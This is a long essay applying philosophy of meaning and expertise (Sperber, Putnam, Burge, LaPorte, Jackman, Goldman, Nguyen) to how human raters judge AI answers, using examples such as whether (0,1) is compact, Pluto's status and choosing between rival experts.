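Sperber examines how people reason with what they only half understand. He distinguishes *intuitive beliefs*, which people use freely as premises, from *reflective beliefs*, which they hold because another belief supports them. For example, Lisa believes that her teacher is reliable and that he said there are millions of "suns", whatever he means by that. She will repeat the sentence and agree when others say it, but she doesn't add its content to her general stock of facts, because she has no concept of her own to represent it with.

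Sperber thought this separation was useful because people who used half-understood claims as freely as well-understood ones could end up with contradictions and not notice. His blog post *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, on the site Cognition and Culture, has a mathematical example. A child hears from a teacher she trusts that there are negative numbers. They don't fit her idea of numbers, but she accepts that they exist and knows that she can write them with a minus sign. Sperber explains that however strongly people hold half-understood beliefs of this kind, they have only a limited commitment to what those beliefs presuppose and entail.

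Another Cognition and Culture post, *Opacity tasting with Dan and Maurice*, discusses the anthropologist Maurice Bloch's objection that the Zande people of central Africa believe in witches in the same way they believe in cows. The post replies that this is a point about what believing feels like, which isn't what Sperber's distinction is about. That seems fair, because a belief can feel completely certain and still play a limited part in someone's reasoning.

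The compactness rater uses the everyday concept as a premise without noticing that the question contains anything they don't understand. Unlike Lisa, they never think "(0,1) is 'compact', whatever that means". An unfamiliar word like "synecdoche" would have been safer, because the rater would know to look it up. Mathematics is full of familiar words with unfamiliar meanings. Because doors are either open or closed, a rater might infer that an open set can't be closed. But the whole number line is both, and the set of numbers from 0 to 1 that includes 1 but not 0 is neither.

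Psychologists have found that people often overestimate how much they understand. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, ran twelve studies of what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. In the first, 16 Yale graduate students rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a cylinder lock, on a seven-point scale. After trying to write detailed explanations of how some of the items worked, they rated their understanding lower. Later studies in the series found a much weaker effect for knowledge of facts, procedures and stories.

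In *Overestimation of Knowledge About Word Meanings*, Kominsky and Keil (2014) found something similar for words. They asked children and adults to estimate how many differences they could give between the meanings of two similar words, and then to list them. Both groups overestimated, and young children did so more. Adults judged their performance accurately on another language task, so general overconfidence probably doesn't explain the result. We would expect this mistake if people confuse somebody else's knowledge of how elms differ from beeches with their own.

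People do recognise that experts can settle some questions about categories. In *Features and Beliefs in the Mental Representation of Categories*, Malt (1990) described objects that seemed halfway between two categories and asked people how to decide what to call them. For natural kinds, such as trees, people tended to say they would ask an expert. For artefacts, such as boats, they were more inclined to say you could call the object whichever you liked. So people's willingness to defer seems to depend on what sort of word they think it is. Unlike the compactness rater, Malt's participants also knew that the case they were judging was difficult.

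None of these experiments involved people rating AI answers, but they suggest that asking raters whether they understand a question is a poor safeguard. Asking them to explain the key term in writing would probably work better, because Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain. It would also reveal raters who understand very little, such as one who explains the term as "small".

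### Which question did the rater answer?

The orangutan man and the arthritis patient would both accept correction, but they would give up different things. If you told the first man that orangutans are apes, he would start saying "orange juice" and still believe what he did about his breakfast. The patient would go on using the word "arthritis" but stop believing he has it in his thigh. So a rater's willingness to accept correction is not enough to decide their case.

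When corrected, the rater could admit a mistake or insist that they only meant "small." Two raters who reacted in these opposite ways could have had the same idea of compactness before the correction and clicked on the same answer.

In a rating task, people judge answers to somebody else's question, so when they go wrong, it is usually more plausible that they made a mistake than that they had a different concept. The rater probably did ask the mathematicians' question, but only just, and mainly because of the task, since their understanding of compactness contributed almost nothing. Segal would say that the rater had a different concept, and his argument is stronger here than it is for the arthritis patient, who knows a good deal about his disease.

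For training a model, it makes little difference who is right. The person who asked about (0,1) has already set the standard, and both raters reward a wrong answer to that question. The rater's own meaning matters more when the rater writes the standard. Suppose a rater writes "reward answers that correctly say which sets are compact". If they mean "compact" as mathematicians use it, they have specified a definite property, even if they know nothing else about it. But if they just want small sets, a mathematician who applied the technical definition would give them the wrong thing.

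A person's willingness to accept correction is evidence of which question they were trying to ask, and it means they will change their verdict if an expert tells them the right answer. But it doesn't help them notice that they need correcting, and it has no effect when nobody is there to correct them. A rater who works through 500 comparisons alone may be entirely willing to defer to an expert and still misunderstand the same word every time it comes up.

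### Setting a standard and catching a wrong answer

A rater needs to know very little to set the standard for "compact", about as little as the diner needs to know to order duck. They need to realise that the word has a technical sense here, have a rough idea of what sort of thing it applies to, and intend to use it in that sense. They don't need to know the definition or be able to recognise even one compact set.

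To notice that an answer violates the standard, the rater needs some way to connect the word "compact" to particular cases, but this can be much less than a definition. Suppose a mathematician tells the rater that a compact set never goes on forever and that an interval with a missing endpoint is never compact. The rater can use the first rule to reject the claim that the whole number line is compact, and the second to reject the same claim about (0,1). Together, the rules give the right verdict on every interval of the number line, and the rater can apply them without having heard of open covers.

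The rules are less useful for sets that aren't intervals, such as the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. This set isn't compact, but it becomes compact if you add 0, and a rater with only the two rules couldn't see why. A rater who understood the Heine–Borel theorem could work out that the set isn't closed without 0, because the numbers come arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it.

The rules also let a rater check only the verdict. Suppose an AI answers that (0,1) is not compact because it contains infinitely many numbers. The reason is wrong even though the verdict is right, since [0,1] also contains infinitely many numbers and is compact. A rater who knows the two rules knows enough to find the mistake, but they will probably mark the answer correct unless they think to try the same argument on [0,1].

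## When the experts themselves are wrong

A rater who follows a mathematician's rules about compact sets relies on those rules being correct. Suppose the rater finds that every expert gives the same answer to another mathematical question, but an AI gives the opposite answer, with an argument the rater can't follow. Whether the AI could be right depends on how expert judgment relates to correctness.

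On one view, *verdict as evidence*, an expert's judgment is evidence of the correct answer but doesn't determine it, as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. If an AI contradicts every expert, the experts are probably right, but the AI may have found a mistake they all share. On the other view, *verdict as definition*, an expert's judgment makes the answer correct, just as parents' choice of a name makes it their baby's name. An answer that contradicts every expert is then wrong for that reason alone, whatever the arguments for it.

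*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) draws a similar distinction for raters. A rater who supplies evidence gives developers a reason to believe something, such as that an output is harmful. A rater with authority gives them a reason to act because of who the rater is, for example a member of a representative sample of the public. Such a rater can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the right answer. Experts can have either role, but calling a panel authoritative doesn't always make it so. Doctors who vote on the safe dose of a drug supply only evidence, because the vote doesn't change what the drug does.

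### Archimedes and the false gold

Putnam's account of meaning implies that a verdict that something is gold is evidence that it is. He imagined a piece of metal that nobody in ancient Greece could have distinguished from gold, though a modern laboratory could. Archimedes would have called it gold, but Putnam held that he would have been wrong, because the Greek word applied to whatever shared the underlying nature of ordinary local gold, and this piece didn't. The tests available at the time were fallible ways of identifying gold.

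A rival view is that "gold" meant whatever passed the tests of the day, so Archimedes was right by the only standard he had. Putnam replied that we could have run further experiments while Archimedes watched. The odd piece might have separated into two metals when melted, or turned to vapour at a different temperature from the rest. Archimedes could then have concluded that it might not be gold without knowing any modern chemistry. This is the best part of the argument because it judges Archimedes by a standard he would have accepted.

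The same reasoning applies to modern assayers, whose tests a future chemist may improve on. People who doubt that there is any truth beyond the best current theory can say that Archimedes was justified in calling the metal gold and that we wouldn't be. Putnam thought they should then stop talking about extensions altogether. A rater who shared their doubt would have to replace "correct" with "justified by the evidence we have", and an answer that contradicted every expert could meet that standard only if it included new evidence.

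### Doubting what a sofa is

Gold has a hidden nature, so it isn't surprising that experts can be wrong about it. Burge argued in a later paper that they can be wrong even about an everyday object whose definition any competent speaker can give.

Sawyer describes Burge's example of a man who speaks English perfectly well and can reliably pick out sofas, but begins to doubt that they are furniture for sitting on. He suspects that they are works of art or religious artefacts and proposes reasonable tests, but he is wrong. Burge then imagines the same man in a world where the objects that look like sofas really are artworks or religious artefacts, and would typically collapse under a person's weight. There he has the same doubts and is right. His only mistake is to think that everyone else takes the objects for furniture.

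Burge concluded that the man has different thoughts in the two worlds, as the arthritis patient does in his two communities. But unlike the patient, this man knows what other people mean by the word. We understand his suggestion and how a test could confirm it. If "sofas are for sitting on" were true just because competent speakers agree on it, he would only be misusing a word, and there would be nothing to test.

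According to Sawyer, Burge thought that competent speakers reach a definition by reflecting on typical examples. Their agreement settles the word's dictionary meaning, but the examples may still show that the definition misdescribes the things it refers to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces several of Burge's arguments to the idea that people can think about things in the world without knowing everything about them. The argument shows that a definition everyone accepts can be false, although the sofa theory itself is very unlikely to be true.

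Another philosopher, Åsa Wikforss, used this point against Burge's arthritis example. If medical experts can be wrong that arthritis affects only the joints, the patient with "arthritis" in his thigh might be right. The imagined community, where doctors use the word more widely, might have a better theory of the same disease, and might even be our own community in the future. Sawyer replies that Burge stipulated that the patient is wrong, and that Wikforss has shown only that the patient's contemporaries couldn't be sure of it. The reply works for the thought experiment, but a rater has no such stipulation to rely on. When an AI reports a disease in a part of the body that the textbooks exclude, it may be misusing a word, or it may be right about something the textbooks have missed.

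### Limits before anyone could define them

The people who know most about a concept may have no sound definition of it. Greenberg gives the example of Isaac Newton, who developed calculus in the seventeenth century. Newton had many thoughts about limits, often correct ones, but his best attempts to explain the concept were confused. Arguably, neither he nor anyone else at the time fully understood it, so there was no expert to defer to.

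A simple calculation shows the difficulty. To find how steeply the curve $y = x^2$ rises at some point, increase $x$ by a small amount $o$. The height rises by

$$(x+o)^2 - x^2 = 2xo + o^2$$

Dividing by $o$ gives the average steepness over that small stretch, $2x + o$. Early users of the calculus then dropped the $o$ and gave the answer as $2x$. The philosopher George Berkeley objected in 1734 that dropping $o$ treats it as zero, even though the division is valid only if $o$ isn't zero.

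Nineteenth-century mathematicians answered it with a definition. A quantity has the limit $L$ as $o$ shrinks if, for any margin of error you choose, the quantity stays within that margin of $L$ whenever $o$ is small enough but not zero. Here, $2x + o$ differs from $2x$ by $o$, so for a margin of 0.001, any $o$ smaller than 0.001 will do, and nobody has to set $o$ to zero.

So the early answer was right by a standard that nobody could state for more than a century. Verdict as definition can account for the answer, since the experts of the time agreed on it. But it does little to explain Berkeley's complaint or the long effort to resolve it, because if the experts' agreement had made their reasoning sound, they would have had nothing to repair.

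Other early answers are harder to judge. Gottfried Leibniz and Leonhard Euler both gave the sum of the endless series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … as 1/2. One later definition makes the sum of a series the limit of its running totals. Here the totals alternate between 1 and 0, so they have no limit. Mathematicians later found a use for a second definition, which takes the limit of the averages of the running totals. Those averages are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, and their limit is 1/2. Leibniz and Euler were wrong by the first definition and right by the second, and it isn't obvious that they were trying to meet either one.

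### Discovering or deciding

Sometimes experts appear to settle a question just by making a decision. In August 2006, the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet in our solar system must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto does not meet the last condition. Astronomers learned nothing new about Pluto from the vote. They had been finding other bodies beyond Neptune, at least one about as large as Pluto, so they had to either call more things planets or stop calling Pluto one.

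Marking "the solar system has nine planets" correct agreed with most astronomers in 2005 but contradicted their definition of a planet by 2007. Astronomers have authority only over the definition. If they all misjudged whether some body had cleared its orbit, they would be wrong about whether it was a planet.

LaPorte (2004), in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, argues that scientists decide what words refer to much more often than philosophers suppose. He thinks biologists stipulated that whales aren't fish, whereas philosophers in the tradition of Putnam and Kripke think biologists discovered it, and that earlier speakers who called whales fish were wrong. Research often turns up several kinds that a word might refer to, and scientists then refine the word's meaning using information that the person who introduced it couldn't have had. Until they do, the word's reference is partly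 indeterminate. LaPorte accepts that samples help to fix what words refer to, but denies that they settle every case.

Chemists faced a choice of this sort when they discovered isotopes, which are atoms with the same nuclear charge but different weights. Heavy water contains deuterium, an isotope about twice as heavy as ordinary hydrogen. *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds* (Hendry, 2006) describes a thought experiment of LaPorte's in which some scientists leave Earth before anyone knows about isotopes and reach a planet whose rivers contain heavy water. Fish from Earth soon die in it, and the travellers conclude that it isn't water. Meanwhile, scientists at home discover isotopes and decide that heavy water is water. LaPorte argues that the travellers made no mistake, because the meaning of "water" when they left Earth hadn't settled whether heavy water counted.

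Hendry disagrees. When Antoine Lavoisier introduced the name "hydrogen" in the 1780s, he intended it for something that survives chemical reactions and helps to explain how its compounds behave. Nuclear charge explains nearly all of that behaviour, and Lavoisier's methods of preparing hydrogen collected atoms with a charge of 1 whatever they weighed. So "hydrogen" already covered deuterium, and when chemists later defined elements by nuclear charge, they recognised a standard they had been following without knowing it. Hendry also regards hydrogen as an extreme case. Heavy water slows various metabolic processes six- or sevenfold, but the heavier isotope of chlorine slows reactions by only about 1%.

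This argument works well for elements, because only one property suited Lavoisier's purposes. Astronomers had no common purpose. Those who study orbits care whether a body dominates its neighbourhood, while those who study surfaces and interiors care more about whether it is round. LaPorte's account therefore seems better for "planet" and Hendry's for "hydrogen".

In *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, Schloeder sides with LaPorte on indeterminacy and uses "mother" as an example. Until embryo transfer became possible, the woman who produced the egg was always the woman who carried the child. Now they can be different people, and the word's earlier meaning doesn't determine which of them is the mother, though there may be excellent reasons for choosing one. Schloeder also thinks LaPorte should give up the idea that samples fix reference, because if they did, the original samples would already have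 settled the matter.

### Can later usage settle earlier meaning?

LaPorte thinks that experts change a word's meaning when they make it precise. Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, argues that their later usage can help determine what the word meant all along. He imagines an island where every bird flies and nothing else does, so the islanders' word "ave" fits "bird" and "flying thing" equally well. If an islander called Edwin first sees a plane in the air, he will call it an ave, and when it lands he will conclude that not all aves are alive. If he first sees it on the ground, he will say it isn't an ave, and when it takes off he will conclude that aves aren't the only things that fly. Either way, Edwin thinks he has always meant the same thing by "ave". Jackman agrees, so on his view what Edwin meant before the plane arrived depends on what happened afterwards.

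This need not involve backwards causation, though it sounds like it does. Jackman compares it to a 1995 claim that Bill Clinton would win re-election in 1996. The claim was true because of what happened in 1996, but the election didn't have to cause anything in 1995.

Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, applies the idea to gold. Before modern chemistry, platinum passed the standard tests for gold. If the large South African deposits of platinum had entered circulation by then, chemists might have ended up saying there were two kinds of gold, as there are two kinds of jade. On this view, Putnam's samples and later events together fixed the extension of "gold". Later experts can still be wrong, though. If chemists adopt a test for gold and never apply it to a certain lump of platinum, the lump isn't gold, even if everybody keeps calling it gold.

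Another philosopher, Jessica Brown, objected that people don't treat future usage as relevant to what they mean now. In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* (2005), Jackman replied that whether they do depends on why the usage changes. "Zipper" became a general word because people forgot it was a brand name, which gave nobody a reason to think earlier speakers were mistaken. But if you learned that in three years biochemists would no longer classify a certain substance as a protein, you would probably take this as evidence that it isn't one now. Jackman thinks we defer to changes that people make for good reasons, and he counts the reclassification of whales as one.

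The planet vote fits neither type neatly. Astronomers had a good reason to treat Pluto and similar bodies alike, but they could have done so by calling them all planets. Jackman's view allows later usage to decide such open cases, so it seems to imply that "Pluto is a planet" was already false in 1990, although nobody could have known it then. LaPorte's view suggests that the sentence was neither true nor false, at least if the word "planet" was as unsettled as the vote made it look. On either view, a developer who reuses ratings from 2005 has to update them.

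### Which reading fits which subject

The two readings fit different subjects, and sometimes different questions within the same subject.

| Subject | What settles the answer | Could all the experts be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural kinds, such as gold | The nature of the things | Yes |
| Mathematics | What follows from the definitions | Yes, about what follows |
| Legal validity | Statutes, precedents and rulings | Lawyers can be; the highest court's rulings bind even when they are mistaken |
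| Diagnostic categories | A cause in some cases, agreed criteria in others | Yes about the cause; no about what the agreed criteria are |
| Matters of taste | The preferences of the people concerned | There may be nothing to be wrong about |

Mathematicians choose their definitions and then discover what follows from them. The definition of "compact" has changed since Maurice Fréchet introduced the term in the 1900s. Under his definition, every bounded set of real numbers is compact, including (0,1). The compactness rater's "yes" would have been right by that definition, but it is wrong by the modern one, however mathematicians vote.

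In law, a ruling can be both binding and mistaken. In 2003, the US Supreme Court overruled a 1986 decision that had allowed states to criminalise gay sex, and said the decision had been wrong from the start. Until then, lower courts had to follow the 1986 decision. A rater judging an answer about the law in 1990 would therefore need to know whether the question was about what courts would enforce or what the constitution permitted.

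Putnam pointed out that some diseases, such as tuberculosis, have a common underlying cause, while others have turned out to be only clusters of symptoms. Every doctor who sees a patient with tuberculosis can miss it. By contrast, the American Psychiatric Association's manual requires at least five of nine symptoms for a major depressive episode. A committee chose that number and could have chosen another. Psychiatrists can still miscount a patient's symptoms, and researchers can argue that the category includes people with different illnesses.

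Coyne notes that, on matters of taste, asking someone which output they prefer needn't be a request for evidence about anything. But whether most people would find a joke offensive is a factual question about those people. If raters disagree about a drug dose, at least one is wrong, whereas their disagreement about the joke may be part of what the developer wants to measure. Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate dimensions and treating each appropriately. For a medical answer, a developer could ask doctors whether the dose is right and a sample of patients whether the tone is kind.

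### When the rater doesn't know what kind of question it is

A lay rater can set a standard for "schizophrenia" without knowing whether the word names a disease with a single cause or a list of criteria. If they intend to use the word as specialists do, they adopt whatever standard the specialists use, including its allowance for error. Chemists use "gold" for a particular element, not for whatever they call gold, so a rater who follows their usage has to accept that all chemists could be wrong about a particular piece of metal. A rater who follows astronomers' use of "planet" is committed to the definition astronomers voted for.

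The rater also has to know whether the person asking the question meant to follow specialists' usage at all. A review of LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that experts persuaded the public that whales aren't fish but never encouraged it to change how it uses "jade". A customer who asks whether a ring is jade probably doesn't care which of the two minerals called jade it contains.

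"Mark an answer correct if it agrees with the experts" is a bad instruction because it makes whatever the experts conclude correct by definition, even in fields where the experts would reject that definition. "Mark an answer correct if it meets the standard that the experts are trying to meet" is closer to what a rater who defers to experts wants. The two instructions will usually produce the same mark. A rater who can't follow the AI's argument should normally mark its answer wrong if every expert disagrees with it, because the experts' agreement is the best evidence the rater has. But only the second instruction gives the developer a reason to change the mark if the AI turns out to be right.

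To find out which kind of question they are dealing with, a rater could ask an expert, "If your field changed its answer tomorrow, would you say that you had been wrong or that the definition had changed?" The expert can answer without explaining any chemistry or astronomy, but the answer isn't always reliable. Many biologists would presumably say that their predecessors discovered that whales aren't fish, but if LaPorte is right, their predecessors chose to use the word "fish" in a way that excludes whales.

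## Choosing an expert and deciding how far to defer

A rater has to find an expert before they can ask one what kind of question they are dealing with. Suppose the compactness rater consults two people who both say they teach topology. One says that (0,1) is compact, and the other says that it isn't. The rater means by "compact" what mathematicians mean by it, so only one of these people is right. But using the word with its expert meaning doesn't help the rater tell which of them is the expert.

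### A novice and two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether people who can't become experts in time can still have good reasons to trust one supposed expert more than another. He calls this the *novice/two-expert problem*. By an expert he means someone who has far more true beliefs about a subject than most people do, and the skill to answer new questions with them. Novices can often see only a person's reputation for expertise, which is different from expertise itself.

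Experts can judge each other by comparing answers, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls calibration. For example, a topologist who meets a stranger at a conference can ask a few questions and check the answers. Calibration would mislead the compactness rater, who thinks that (0,1) is compact and would therefore pick an adviser who makes the same mistake.

Another philosopher, John Hardwig, concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert has to be blind, because the layperson doesn't have the expert's reasons. Goldman thinks this is too pessimistic. A juror who didn't see a crime can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Similarly, a novice who doesn't know why a conclusion is true may still have reasons to think the expert has good reasons for it. Burge and others hold that we are entitled to believe what people tell us unless we have a stronger reason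 not to, but that principle doesn't help when two people contradict each other.

Goldman considers five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between two rival experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

### Arguments, credentials and motives

The rater could listen to the two topologists argue. Some of their claims will be *exoteric*, Goldman's word for claims that a novice can check. But most of the important steps will be *esoteric*, meaning that only experts can check them, so the rater usually can't accept a conclusion based on the argument itself. Goldman suggests that the rater can still learn from how the debate goes. If one speaker rebuts every point and the other never rebuts any, the best explanation may be that the first speaker knows more.

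A novice can't distinguish a good rebuttal from one that only sounds good. Goldman concedes that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. Grundmann, in the survey chapter *Experts*, doubts that debate performance should carry substantial weight. That doubt seems right for the compactness question, where "The interval is only one unit long" is a quick and confident reply to an argument about open covers, and much easier to follow than the argument.

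Credentials are easier to check. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, since examiners award a degree when they believe a student has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. A degree in mathematics would give the rater a good reason to prefer a topologist to a confident stranger on a forum. Degrees are less useful when both sides have them. Levy notes that Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of people who set out to spread doubt about established science. Grundmann cites Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Credentials show that somebody was once competent, but a competent person can still hold a particular opinion for bad reasons.

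Novices can often find out about an expert's motives without knowing anything about the subject. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may choose to study drugs they expect to do well, but a patient would still be sensible to ask who funded a study.

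Motives are harder to compare when both sides have a reason to be biased. Climate scientists accuse sceptics of taking oil money, and the sceptics reply that climate scientists depend on grants. Levy thinks the sceptics are wrong to equate the two, but that seeing why takes expertise. The tobacco industry, for example, paid for genuine research into rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, so an outsider might have found nothing wrong with the work. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating its results to attract funding. A novice who compared the views of people in that field would find that they agreed.

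### How much agreement is worth

If the rater can't decide between two topologists, it seems natural to consult other topologists. How much this helps depends on how the topologists reached their answers.

Suppose the rater starts out thinking that (0,1) is as likely to be compact as not, and that each of three mathematicians has a 70% chance of answering correctly. (Real topologists would do far better.) If all three say no, and each worked it out independently, the probability that they are right is

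$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} = \frac{0.343}{0.370} \approx 0.93$$

But if two of them copied the third, they would have agreed whether the third was right or wrong. Their agreement therefore adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 70%.

Goldman gives a general condition for when another opinion adds something. Let $H$ be the claim, $X$ the fact that one expert believes it, and $Y$ the fact that another expert believes it too. Then $Y$ gives the novice more reason to believe $H$ only if

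$$P(Y \mid X, H) > P(Y \mid X, \text{not-}H)$$

An additional expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the original expert is right than when the original expert is wrong. A devoted follower of a guru always agrees, so both probabilities are 1 and the agreement adds nothing. The same is true of a less devoted follower who agrees 40% of the time, whether or not the guru is right.

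Most experts are somewhere between copying and complete independence. Suppose two of the mathematicians each have a 50% chance of copying the third and otherwise work out the answer themselves. If the third is right, each of the two agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. If the third is wrong, each agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The ratio is about 1.3, compared with 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, for an independent expert. Agreement among all three then raises the probability that the answer is right to about 80%.

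A small group of independent experts can outweigh a larger group whose members all follow one person. If three independent mathematicians say no, and a guru and nine followers say yes, the ten count as one opinion. If everyone is right 70% of the time, the probability that the answer is no is about 84%. Goldman says he wouldn't advise a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary biologists even if the creationists outnumbered the biologists.

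Experts can talk to each other and still be independent in this sense. A mathematician might hear a colleague's proof, look for objections that the colleague never considered, and find that none of them works. This mathematician's agreement is useful because they could have noticed a mistake. By contrast, Max, a character in Grundmann's chapter, knows no advanced mathematics but has a friend, Andrew, a world-famous mathematician who answers all his questions. Max's answers are almost always right, so it would make sense for a rater to ask him if Andrew were away, but pointless to ask them both.

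The difficulty is finding out how independent the experts are. The philosopher John Pollock suggested that we may assume independence unless we have evidence against it. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same sources. Three mathematicians who studied from the same faulty textbook may all repeat its mistake, and asking a fourth who used it won't help.

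Levy adds that scientists can't do their work without relying on each other. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust and would be suspicious of a result that conflicted with it. The healthy amount of reliance varies by field, and he thinks only people in the field can judge it. So when climate sceptics complain of groupthink, a novice can't easily show that they are wrong.

Grundmann is more optimistic and regards consensus among scientists as the best indicator available to laypeople. He admits that this is circular, since a novice has to know who the experts are before counting them. To avoid the circle, he treats membership of the scientific community as a basic sign of competence, because science normally admits trained people, rewards criticism and lets rival views compete. A layperson should withdraw this trust on learning that a field has stopped working that way,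 as Soviet biology did when the state imposed Trofim Lysenko's theories. This is good practical advice for most raters. In the compactness case, they would believe what mathematicians agree on and get the right answer immediately.

### Claims that anyone can check later

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. But checking whether an expert's past answers were right seems to require the knowledge that the novice lacks.

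His solution is that a claim can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Take the claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether this was true, but on the day itself anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see. If somebody's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, novices can conclude that the person has a way of knowing that they don't have, without finding out what it is. Similarly, you may not know why your air conditioning failed, but you can tell whether the technician's repair worked.

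A correct prediction is more impressive when there were many ways to get it wrong. Someone guessing the day of an event in a particular year has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and a chance of about 1 in 133,000 of being right for two events. Someone answering ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. If a thousand people try this, about one should succeed, and a novice who hears only about that person will be badly misled.

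A few verified experts can lead a novice to many more. If people with good track records train or vouch for others, the novice can reasonably expect those others to be competent too. But Goldman admits that a novice often can't get those records. A juror, for example, isn't free to leave the courtroom and investigate an expert witness's past predictions.

Some subjects also don't produce suitable predictions. Grundmann lists history, philosophy and mathematics among them, and points out that many scientific predictions come true only in laboratories, where laypeople can't interpret the results. Some mathematical claims are easy to check. Anyone can confirm that 2,491 is 47 times 53 by multiplying, however hard it was to find those factors. But no event will ever show the rater that (0,1) isn't compact.

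A visible success may prove less than it seems. In Levy's example, a mechanic replaces your brake pads and the new ones work well. This shows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that you needed new ones. Levy also notes that experts still disagree about whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered death rates, so a novice could hardly judge whether their forecasts were right.

### Does it take expertise to choose an expert?

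Levy accepts that Goldman's five kinds of evidence are relevant and that people use them, but he objects that people who trust the wrong experts use them too. Someone who rejects climate science may check credentials and funding carefully, but rely on different institutions to tell them which credentials count and which funding corrupts. Levy concludes that people can use these checks to extend their existing trust to new cases, but not to find out whether that trust was well placed to begin with.

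He argues that a novice who wanted to do more than this would have to decide whether a consensus had formed in a healthy way, or whether a grant had distorted the results. These are questions for specialists. Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when an expert in one field judges questions in another, and they generally regard the resulting opinions as unreliable. If a physicist's opinion about lockdowns is suspect for this reason, a novice's opinion about which epidemiologist to believe should be at least as suspect.

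Levy's argument works well for long public disputes, especially when one side deliberately imitates expertise. He says that if a track record could easily settle a dispute, people would already have used it to do so, which means his examples are the cases in which novices have the least evidence to judge by. By contrast, every topology textbook answers the compactness question, and nobody is paying for research to the contrary. Levy would point out that a rater who checks a textbook is trusting publishers and universities, but it's hard to believe that this trust is no better founded than a conspiracy theorist's.

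He recommends improving people's surroundings rather than their skill at picking experts, for example by making sure that reliable sources reach more people than unreliable ones. Developers of AI systems could do something similar by recruiting and testing the experts themselves, so that each lay rater doesn't have to. The developers would then face the novice's problem, but with more time and money to spend on it.

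### Fields with no outside test

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen explains why trust in some experts is better supported than trust in others. He calls a field *obvious* if it has results that an average adult can judge. Few people can follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they can see that planes rarely crash, so they have a reason to trust the field as a whole and therefore the licences it grants. In a *subtle* field, only experts can tell good work from bad. Number theory is probably subtle, since most people can't tell a good proof from a page of mechanically generated nonsense.

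Outsiders can sometimes judge a subtle field by the success of an obvious one that relies on it. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and nuclear reactors work, so an outsider has some reason to trust particle physicists. The same is probably true of topology, because engineers and physicists rely on parts of mathematics that use it. Nguyen calls subtle fields without such links *cognitive islands*, and he thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples. If he is right, a cruel person can't identify a good moral adviser by looking at the results of the advice, because seeing which results are good takes some moral judgment.

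The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that moral expertise is useless because the people who need it can't recognise it. Nguyen replies that most people are neither complete novices nor complete experts. Someone might know that their jokes about race tend to hurt people and have a friend whose judgment has been good on other moral questions. They can reasonably trust that friend about the next joke. People can even find reasons to think someone else is wiser than they are. If your adviser keeps giving you arguments that you come to regard as better than your own, they probably understand the subject better than you do.

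But this method relies on the person's own judgment being roughly sound. A racist will tend to admire more extreme racists, take their advice and become worse. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*. It is alarming because it requires no laziness or dishonesty: the racist may seek out advice and test it conscientiously, but always with the same faulty judgment. Trusting everybody equally isn't an obvious remedy. In Bert Baumgaertner's computer models, which Nguyen discusses, equal trust improved people's beliefs only when the more confident people were also more likely to be right.

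People whose moral views differ will choose different moral experts, so they can't settle their disagreement by appointing a panel. A developer can defend its choice of doctors to people who dislike the doctors' conclusions by pointing to how their patients fared, but it has no comparable defence for a panel of moral experts, whose members will probably reflect the moral views of whoever picked them.

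### Weighting advisers by their mistakes

If the right answers eventually become known, a novice doesn't have to investigate the advisers. Computer scientists have developed methods of *prediction with expert advice*, which combine advisers' opinions according to how well each has done so far. The advisers could be people, AI models or both.

In a simple version, the novice gives each of $N$ advisers a weight of 1. On each yes-or-no question, the novice picks the answer whose supporters have the larger total weight. Once the right answer is known, the novice halves the weight of every adviser who was wrong.

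This guarantees that the novice won't do much worse than the best adviser. Whenever the novice makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer, so halving it removes at least a quarter of the total. After $M$ mistakes by the novice, the total is therefore at most $N(3/4)^M$. An adviser who has made $m$ mistakes still has a weight of $(1/2)^m$, and no single weight can exceed the total. So

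$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m \le N\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^M, \quad \text{which gives} \quad M \le 2.41\,(m + \log_2 N)$$

If the best of eight advisers makes 10 mistakes, the novice makes at most 31, even over thousands of questions. The proof holds even if the advisers are dishonest or not independent, and even if the novice doesn't understand what they say.

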